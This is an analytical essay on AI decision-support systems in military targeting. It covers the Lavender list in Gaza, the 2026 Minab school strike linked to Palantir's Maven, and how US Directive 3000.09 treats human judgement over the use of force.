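Even with enough reviewers, the army might attack thousands of lawful targets it would once have left alone. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany fear that this would erode restraint without anyone breaking the law, since the law permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them. Their suggestions include a presumption that software-assisted strikes are illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, and a rule allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky accepts that "high-value" would be hard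 to define, and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

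## The Lavender target list in Gaza

During the war in Gaza that began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used software called Lavender to help find suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers still had to approve every strike. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reports that this approval was often a formality for junior suspects. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published the investigation in April 2024. The Israeli military rejects its account.

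### What the officers described

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and analysts built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, and analysts didn't know who most of the junior members were.

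According to the officers, Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. It learned the features of known militants from data about them, then searched for those features in everyone else. The features are secret, but a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine that looks for features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. The researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), explain this kind of scoring as positive-unlabelled learning, in which the software has examples of known militants but no matching set of known civilians. That is risky in a war because displaced families also change phones and addresses.

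Lavender gave people scores, and someone had to set the threshold above which a person was marked. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. When the threshold was low, those marked included police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had also used data on employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, which made the software more likely to pick out people with civilian patterns of communication.

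About two weeks into the war, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it had correctly identified 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. For junior suspects, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man, since the groups' military wings have no women. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

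Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. The air force usually bombed these homes at night. Three officers said it used only unguided bombs against junior suspects, to save more expensive ones. Two said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect. It reportedly allowed more than 100 for a few senior commanders.

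### Denials and later evidence

The Israel Defence Forces (IDF) gave their first full reply in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024). They denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and called Lavender "simply a database". In a longer account, the IDF (2024) say that an analyst must identify each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF updated this account in October 2026 and still call the main allegations completely false.

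| Question | Unnamed officers | Israeli military | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | Scores people as likely militants | Cross-references existing intelligence for analysts | A commander described a scoring system in a 2023 lecture |
| How did people check a junior suspect? | They confirmed in about 20 seconds that he was male | An analyst examined the intelligence independently | Outsiders can't inspect the system |
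| How often was it wrong? | In about 10% of cases | Gives no figure, but says its tools reduce errors | Nobody independent has audited the 10% |
| How many civilian deaths did the army allow? | 15 or 20 for each junior suspect | Commanders assess each strike individually | An order of 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 |

The lecture makes part of the denial hard to believe. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre, whom Abraham identifies as "Col. Yoav", described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that it had used the system in 2021. But he didn't name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to generate targets on a large scale.

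The military mostly describes its rules for the checks, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if the officers were breaking the rules, but the officers say the army authorised the shortcut, which contradicts the military's account.

Later reporting has established more about the limits on civilian deaths than about Lavender. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) describes an investigation that drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It traced the limit of 20 to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, while Hamas fighters were still in southern Israel. The military acknowledges using numerical thresholds, but how it used them is disputed. It says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm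 would be excessive.

In 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) reports that all 24 of its Israeli witnesses are anonymous. One alleges that commanders approved risking 500 civilian deaths to kill a single target. The military denies planning or approving any strike with an expected toll close to that. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that only one interviewee makes the claim, that the witnesses discuss different subjects, and that the film-makers gave the military no chance to reply before release. The Guardian, which produced the film, says some witnesses took part in final authorisations. *NAZA* adds testimony but doesn't independently test the 2024 investigation,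 because Abraham worked on both.

The overall death toll is less disputed than it was. Ben Daniel (2026) writes in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and that Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted around 70,000 in January. Neither figure shows how many people died because Lavender had marked someone.

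### What 90% accuracy leaves out

A 10% error rate would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The real number could be higher, because the 90% accuracy figure came from a sample taken at a particular time and the threshold for marking people kept changing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict threshold marks 20,000 people and gets 90% right, which means 2,000 mistakes. Lowering it adds 17,000 people with weaker evidence against them, of whom only 60% are militants. That adds 6,800 mistakes and raises the error rate for the whole list to 24%, more than twice what officers relying on the original sample would expect.

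The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is a broader category than lawful targets. Members of an armed group's military wing are lawful targets, but Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians. One of the officers asked whether someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or had left it, counted as an operative.

Checking for a male voice could catch mistakes where a militant had given his phone to a woman, such as his wife. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes involved a phone that had passed to a son, a brother or another man, and the check would miss all of these.

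An officer who defended the practice said there was no time to verify every junior suspect. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, they take about 12,300 hours, which 50 analysts could complete in a month of eight-hour shifts. Twenty minutes might not be enough to establish a suspect's identity, but it would let an analyst check more than the suspect's sex. If an army knew that about one name in ten was wrong and could have assigned 50 analysts to the checks, it would find it hard to argue that it had done everything feasible to verify its targets, as the rule of precautions requires.

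### Why Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon

Lavender is a decision support system, not an autonomous weapon. It has no weapon attached to it, and even on the officers' account, people approved the targets, chose the bombs and flew the aircraft. The ban the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons aimed at people would therefore not cover it. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) makes the same distinction about Habsora, or "the Gospel", a related Israeli system that suggests buildings instead of people.

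But a threshold score works much like a target profile, because anyone who reaches it can become a target without a person considering the evidence about him. If the officers are right, B. had the authority to stop an attack, but the only information that could have given him a reason to was hearing a woman's voice. The objection that machines reduce people to data also applies, as does the worry about who can answer for a mistake. Woodcock and Rehak also place Lavender at an earlier stage than the attack itself, but still conclude that its use violated humanitarian law.

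### If people had made the list by hand

Critics of Lavender often treat two possible wrongs as one. Commanders may have given orders that permitted too many civilian deaths, and officers may have relied on a machine's classification without examining it.

Suppose the air force bombs 1,000 homes, each containing a marked man and five civilians, and everyone inside dies. If 10% of the men are wrongly marked, 100 of the strikes kill six civilians each and the other 900 kill five each, for a total of 5,100. If analysts instead made the list by hand without mistakes, the 100 wrongful strikes wouldn't happen, but the other 900 would still kill 4,500 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent only about 12% of the civilian deaths, because the rest result from the decision to bomb men at home with their families.

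The order permitting up to 20 civilian deaths preceded the reported decision to adopt Lavender's list automatically by about two weeks, which helps to separate the two. B. said that the limit for junior suspects later fell from 15 to five, which made attacking "really difficult", and then rose again. Commanders could evidently change how many civilians were at risk without changing the software.

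Numerical limits aren't wrong in themselves. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* points out that the law requires armies to estimate civilian harm, and that an estimate can lead them to change the weapon, warn residents or cancel the strike. This is a fair defence of estimating, but it doesn't justify treating 20 civilian deaths as acceptable for any junior fighter without considering what killing him would achieve. The officers describe that practice, which the military denies.

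Relying on the list without checking it would still be wrong under much stricter orders. If the army attacked suspects only when they were alone, it could still kill a man in an empty street because he uses his cousin's old phone. No one else would die, but nobody would have looked at the evidence that he was a fighter. A handmade list would have the same fault if clerks added up suspicious features and nobody read the files. Careful analysts would avoid this fault but could make other mistakes, and B. trusted the statistics more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

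A handmade list would also have been much shorter. The commander of Unit 8200 complained in his book of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, but that bottleneck limits the damage that permissive orders can do. *الذكاء الاصطناعي في حرب الإبادة* (Arab48, 2026) reports a calculation by Yagil Levy and a colleague at the Open University of Israel. If an army using software made 90% fewer errors per target but attacked 300 times as many targets, it would misidentify 30 times as many people. So people gave the orders, but the software may have made it possible to carry them out on this scale.

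People chose Lavender's training data, accepted its error rate and lowered the threshold, so its use does not leave the kind of responsibility gap Sparrow described. B. was responsible for what he approved, but those who told him a voice check was enough are more to blame.

### Does systematic killing erode restraint?

Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that debates about autonomous weapons focus too much on atrocities committed in anger. Some of the worst killing in history was cold and organised. They worry about violence in which classification, calculation and efficiency matter most, because it degrades both the people it targets and the people who carry it out.

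They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken moral inhibitions. Authorisation lets people feel that someone above them has settled the moral question. Routinisation breaks the killing into small tasks, so people have fewer chances to object. Dehumanisation places the victims outside the group to whom moral rules apply. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting enemy bodies, which gave soldiers a reason to count almost anyone as an enemy. The American drone programme first targeted senior terrorists and later killed many minor figures. Barack Obama, who oversaw much of it as president, said the machinery "started becoming too easy".

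Renic and Schwarz wrote this about autonomous weapons, but people made the decisions in all of these examples. In *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023) they extended the argument to Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where people were still in the loop. Some of the testimony in Abraham's investigation fits this argument closely. One officer added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Another said it didn't matter if an attack was called off, because 36,000 more targets were waiting. B. said the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier".

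It is harder to show that the system caused the loss of restraint. The army widened its targets and raised its limits at the start of the war, before officers had a routine to get used to and when many of them were grieving. Ben Daniel recounts a report that about 48 hours into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. Five weeks into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000. This suggests that political demand came first and the software helped to meet it. Renic and Schwarz also accept that military organisation and the laws of war are systems. A list of hospitals that pilots must not bomb also classifies buildings, but its purpose is to protect people.

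Defenders of the software can therefore reply that it could improve precautions if commanders used the time it saved to check each target more carefully. Suppose gathering the intelligence on one suspect takes eight hours by hand and one hour with software. A team with 80 working hours a day could investigate 10 suspects by hand. With the software, it could process 80 suspects, or process the same 10 and spend seven more hours on each, finding out who uses the phone, who else lives in the house and whether a smaller bomb would be enough. Tracking software that reports when a man comes home could also report when he is away from his family, if officers can be confident that he is carrying the phone.

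The IDF says its tools make analysis more precise and reduce harm to civilians. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, accepts that AI could refine targeting, but finds that the evidence points more to speed than to accuracy. It adds that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. The officers' testimony suggests why the time saved wasn't used for checking. B. said his superiors shouted at his team to bring them more targets, and he didn't mention anyone asking how many names the team had rejected.

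## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American planners had apparently taken the school for a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school had a football pitch and a website, so it should have been easier to identify than the people Lavender marked, whose status was often hard to establish. Several stages of human review still failed to catch the mistake.

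The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times republished as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon hasn't published that inquiry, so outsiders can't check the officials' statements against it.

### The dead

Al Jazeera (2026) reported 165 deaths three days after the strike. Iranian state media reported at least 175, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), or 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, 15 of them six years old, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes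 in Iran* (2026).

The UN mission's figure is the best available because it is close to the prosecutor's and lower than those in the state media. In March a journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* objected that every figure came from the Iranian regime, which was a fair caution then. The mission has since made its own count, and Airwars, a group that researches deaths in war, has recorded the victims' names and ages, as Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* explains.

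Al Jazeera concluded in early March that the targeting was probably deliberate. The UN mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the neighbouring base had caused the damage. This means someone chose to hit the building, but it does not show that they knew children were inside.

### How the error survived

The building was once inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. The table compares what happened at the site with what the Americans did about it. The date of the first wall comes from an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The removal of the guard posts comes from doc.surf's *2026 Minab school attack*, and most of the rest comes from the Los Angeles Times.

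| When | At the site | In American intelligence and planning |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | The building stands inside the compound's perimeter | Analysts classify the site as military |
| 2013–2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide it from the base, and the compound's guard posts disappear | The classification stays the same |
| 2018 | Satellite images show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | The classification stays the same |
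| 2019 | The school is operating openly | An analyst notes the changes, in a system with no connection to the main database |
| Late February 2026 | The school is still open | The site becomes a recommended target for the first day |
| 28 February 2026 | Children are in class, since Saturday is a working day in Iran | Two Tomahawks hit the school |

There were other missed chances besides the 2019 note. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old target intelligence.

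Planning then sped up. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, leaving planners only days to assess and approve the target list, according to The New Indian Express. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* states that planners had reportedly added hundreds of new locations to the lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, each with a large file, some of it several years old.

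No one from the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams looked at the site. These specialists map who lives and works around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. The Biden administration had expanded their work after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians the military had misidentified. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of the teams. The one at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack on Iran, went from 10 people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that commanders had also decided not to involve the group in planning. The group's review had become routine but was never compulsory, and the officials weren't sure it would have raised questions about Minab.

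### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data, such as satellite images and intelligence reports, and helps staff plan attacks. In the Iran war, the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). In earlier wars, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each would serve the operation's aims. Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

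The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old military label, and Maven included it among the targets recommended for the first day. The site then passed through the later stages of review, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders.

No source shows that software decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, says humans kept the final authority over what to strike and when. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) presents this as his assessment, not as a finding of the inquiry.

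Early reports suggested that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had helped choose the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes reports that a version of Maven using Claude had supported a number of American strikes, though perhaps not this one. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* finds that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part. Anthropic's chief executive has said he doesn't know whether or how the military used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

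According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are easy to misapply to the Minab strike, because nobody has reported that Maven misread a picture of the school. It apparently received incorrect information from the database and passed it on.

### Old data, trust in software, or the pace of the assault

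Some commentators think the real cause was bad record-keeping. The essay summarised in Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* points to an entry in a Defense Intelligence Agency database that nobody had updated after the building became a school. A clerk working from paper files could have copied the same mistake. The outdated entry is the best explanation of why the site was on the target list, but it doesn't explain why nobody noticed the error in 2026.

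The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also blamed too much reliance on AI. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If they were less careful as a result, this was an unusual form of automation bias. They took the absence of a warning as evidence that the machine had checked, rather than accepting a warning or label it had produced. The available reports don't establish how many people made this assumption, or whether any of them handled the Minab file.

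A third explanation is that commanders and politicians chose a pace that made careful review impossible. In a hypothetical case where planners had four days to review 1,000 targets, ten civilian harm specialists working 12 hours a day would have had nearly 29 minutes for each target, and one specialist would have had less than three. The real team had only one person, who apparently took no part in the review. At such a pace, that person could have given little advice even to a commander who wanted it.

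Planners set this pace because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. A missile launcher that survives the first day may kill American soldiers or people in allied cities on the second. This is a strong reason to hit launchers and command posts quickly, but a much weaker reason to hit a fixed building based on an old file. According to Minab's mayor, the compound had been closed for about 15 years. If planners had postponed the 50 targets with the oldest evidence, they could still have struck 950 on the first day.

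These three explanations are compatible. The school was on the list because of the old entry, and the pace made it less likely that anyone would question that entry. Misplaced trust in Maven may have made that even less likely, but the evidence for this explanation is the weakest. Maven's clearest contribution was to make the pace possible, because staff who needed hours for each list could hardly have prepared so many targets in the time available.

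### Approval without examination

The Minab strike had human reviewers. Their confidence in the target's military classification stayed high from one stage to the next, according to The New Indian Express. The reports don't describe what each reviewer did, but they could all have answered their own questions correctly and approved the strike without anyone asking whether the building was still a naval facility. A lawyer might have confirmed that a Revolutionary Guard naval facility is a lawful target, a weapons specialist might have worked out which missile would destroy a building of that size, and a commander might have judged that the attack would help to cripple the Guard's navy.

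Each approval can also make the next reviewer more confident without adding any evidence. If five reviewers read the same database entry, they may all miss the same mistake. But the fifth sees four approvals and may reasonably think that four people have checked the site independently.

Additional Protocol I, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not being used for military purposes. Because this presumption applies only when the attacker has doubts, the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is more useful here. That duty applies even to an attacker who feels certain.

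### Who failed in which duty

The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 did the first part of the job, and may have had no means of correcting the main database. More of the blame belongs to the officials who ran two systems that didn't share corrections. They had a duty to make sure one analyst's findings could reach the people choosing targets.

The planners had a duty to verify the target, and they didn't need secret intelligence to do it, since commercial satellite images showed the walls and the playground. If some of them assumed that Maven had checked it, they relied on a service that Palantir says it never provided. This mistake is easier to excuse in a junior officer with a few minutes for each target than in the people who trained her and set her workload.

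Commanders decided how much time she had and whether the civilian harm team would take part. If CNN's sources are right, some senior officers also knew that target intelligence was out of date and had the authority to order new checks, so they would have less excuse than anyone else in uniform.

A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but they say users of such tools often come to expect things that aren't in the contract. Designers also have some duty to prevent misunderstandings they can foresee, so a contract can't settle the whole moral question. Palantir employs former senior officers at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software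 running, so it was well placed to find out what users believed, but it isn't known whether it did. A line on the screen stating that nobody had rechecked the classification would have been easy to add.

Political leaders demanded the assault, cut the staff who might have questioned its targets, and have mostly failed in their duty to explain the deaths. Hegseth promised in March to share the truth "when we have it". Cooper conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran and by July was suggesting that images of the attack might be AI-generated, according to The UnPopulist's *The Pentagon Under the ‘Most Transparent’ Administration Is Sitting on Its Report* (2026).

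Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No release had been reported by early December. A separate intelligence review may never have reached its final phase. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a CNN report, says the Pentagon finished two phases of its damage assessment within a week but never authorised the third, which was meant to identify the cause of the mistake.

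The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to send its report on the strike to the armed services committee within 30 days of the report's completion. This may have little effect, because the 30 days need not begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing, as it still did in October. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

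Whether anyone committed a crime is a separate question from who failed in a duty. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The White House and the State Department dismissed the finding by attacking the Human Rights Council, which had appointed the mission, and gave no alternative account of the strike. The Asser Institute argues that the lack of precautions was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that the people who chose the target could hardly deny that they at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians. This argument seems weak when applied to a reviewer who sincerely believed the label, because she can't consciously accept a risk that never occurred to her. It is more plausible for a senior officer who heard the warnings and went ahead.

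A school doesn't become a lawful target because of who owns it, and officers' children are civilians. Some people have also suggested that the school's ties to the Revolutionary Guard reduce American responsibility. The Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that it served the children of the Guard's navy, and The Insider quotes messages from people in Minab who said that it belonged to the Guard and stood inside the base. If these accounts are right, Iranian officials may share some blame for putting pupils beside a military site.

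### What the approver should have seen

The person who approved the strike needed evidence that could have contradicted the label. Most of it already existed.

| What the approver could have seen | What it would have shown at Minab |
|---|---|
| The date when someone last confirmed how the site was used | The military label was years old |
| A recent satellite image beside the one behind the label | Walls, separate entrances and a football pitch |
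| Notes from other intelligence systems | The analyst's remarks from 2019 |
| A search of public sources for the location | The school's website |
| An assessment by the civilian harm team | Probably a school in use on a Saturday morning |

The process also needs a rule for when this evidence is missing. If nobody has confirmed a site's use within, say, a year, the software could keep it off the list until someone does. The people proposing a target would then have to justify it, instead of the approver having to find a reason to doubt it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 targets failed this test and each took 20 minutes to recheck. That is about 67 hours of work, which nine analysts could finish in an eight-hour shift. Some sites would take much longer, and planners could leave those for a later day.

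Software could do part of this work. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the matter said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is probably an improvement, since a program can compare thousands of entries with recent images faster than any staff could. But Centcom's personnel trusted Maven to find stale intelligence even before it had these functions, and the additions give them more reason to rely on it.

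Suppose 10 entries on a list are out of date and the new check catches eight. The other two reach reviewers without a warning, and the reviewers may assume those sites are safe to attack. The screen should show what the software compared and how recent its images were. Centcom could measure the miss rate by running the check on old entries for bases that have since become schools or clinics, and give that rate to every approver.

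## The United States rule on human judgement

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, governs how the armed forces design, test, approve and use weapons that can attack with some independence. It didn't cover Maven, which listed the Minab school among its recommended targets, because Maven isn't a weapon. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. The directive binds only that department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has also played an active part in drone warfare.

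### What the directive allows

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, or even to supervise the weapon, and it sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapon systems. A Pentagon official nevertheless claimed, in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

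The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't. If Iryna, the Ukrainian drone operator, locks her drone on to one truck, the drone is semi-autonomous, but it is autonomous if she sends it along 30 kilometres of road to attack any military truck it finds.

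Classification can also depend on how soldiers use a weapon. A missile that finds its target after launch may count as semi-autonomous if its crew follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when its sensor switches on. If the crew fired it carelessly, the same missile could hit something else. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need an update.

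### The duties behind the design rules

The directive gives mostly practical reasons for its detailed rules, such as preventing unintended attacks, but each rule also serves a moral duty.

| What the directive requires | Duty it serves |
|---|---|
| Controls that trained operators readily understand, showing which actions are theirs and which are the system's | To know what one is doing when using force |
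| Clear feedback on the system's status | To notice when the weapon has stopped doing what its user intended |
| Clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions | To start an attack deliberately and stop it if the reasons for it change |
| Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, with more tests after changes | Not to expose civilians or one's own troops to a risk nobody has measured |
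| Attacks that stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or wait for the operator's input | To keep the attack within what the commander decided |
| Reviews by three senior officials before development and again before fielding | To have someone with enough authority answer for accepting the risk |

The interface rules concern the operator's understanding of the machine more than her understanding of the target. Dana, the air defence operator, had a readable screen and a clearly marked button, but nobody had told her about the air ambulance. A strict reviewer could still reject her screen, because the directive says the interface exists so that operators can make informed decisions about targets. But the directive sets no minimum time for those decisions, and it does not require every weapon to have a way to call off an attack after launch. A drone without a radio link could pass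 the review if it reliably ended its search on time.

The testing rules are stronger. They require further tests when software changes, which addresses the risk that an update will invalidate earlier results. The directive also counts human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as causes of system failure. This improves on the aircraft certification rules Elish criticised, which left out failed handovers to the pilot.

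The directive requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and it explains that this doesn't mean eliminating risk by never attacking. That is reasonable, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. Even a low error rate means many wrongful attacks if a force launches enough drones. A new kind of target or a substantial change in the software can trigger a new senior review, but the directive doesn't list a large increase in the number of launches as a trigger.

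Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as missiles, provided they meet certain conditions. The air defence exemption exists because people are too slow to stop some attacks. It would probably cover a Patriot battery like the one that shot down the Tornado, though the testing and interface rules would still apply. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review.

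Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop (2023) reported nine months after the revision that the Pentagon was staying quiet about them. An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, gives a rare look at related practice. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the office surveyed officials from 10 military AI projects, some of them weapons. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. These answers don't prove that anyone broke the directive, because some projects were at an early stage and the guidelines aren't binding. But by February, the division that trains staff on the guidelines had filled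 only three of its 10 authorised posts.

### "Judgment" or "control"

American officials prefer "judgment" because they think a person can make the important decision before the weapon selects a target. Under the directive, senior reviewers look for human judgement in the "planning and employment processes", which include choosing where and when to use the weapon. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American diplomats argued that no single level of judgement suits every situation. They added that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the system recommends may have control but exercises little judgement.

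Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft identification experiment in nine countries, was the Pentagon official in charge of updating the directive in 2022. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Nguyen, argues that the right way to govern military AI is to keep humans responsible and accountable. On this view, a captain who switches on a ship's gun in empty sea has exercised enough judgement, even though she approves none of its shots.

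But good judgement at launch doesn't help if the situation changes and nobody can stop the weapon. The directive's limits on time and area partly address this problem, because they are a form of control.

Critics object that "appropriate" sets no minimum. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify the phrase, which the department had kept from 2012. The Arms Control Association also noted that the new text did not explain it. Suppose one commander sends a drone over a valley for two hours after studying recent images, and another sends one for two days relying on an old map. Officials could call both levels of judgement appropriate without contradicting the phrase.

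The law of war is vague too, but foreign governments and courts can dispute an army's reading of it. By contrast, the department that wants a weapon also decides, largely in private, whether the weapon meets its own standard. The department could keep its flexibility and still set a minimum if reviewers published, for each type of weapon, which decisions a person must make, what she must know and how much time she must have.

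### A new doctrine and an overdue directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the manual that explains how the armed forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon didn't publish it, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and NDTV carried the report. The doctrine says a human starts each action in current systems, and it describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

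Under such an arrangement, an action goes ahead unless the person monitoring it objects, as under the "command by negation" that the captain of the Vincennes practised. That person needs enough time and evidence to intervene. It also matters what the AI starts, since turning a camera towards a suspicious vehicle is very different from firing at it. The published passages don't specify which actions the planners have in mind.

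The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas", and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying any. It cautions against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This can be true of current practice even if the doctrine prepares for a different practice.

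On 5 June President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to produce it and requires a review every year. The new version must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. For a weapon, corrective action might come only after the first wrongful attack. The memorandum uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" in a criticism of America's competitors, but it doesn't require the Pentagon to keep the standard of human judgement.

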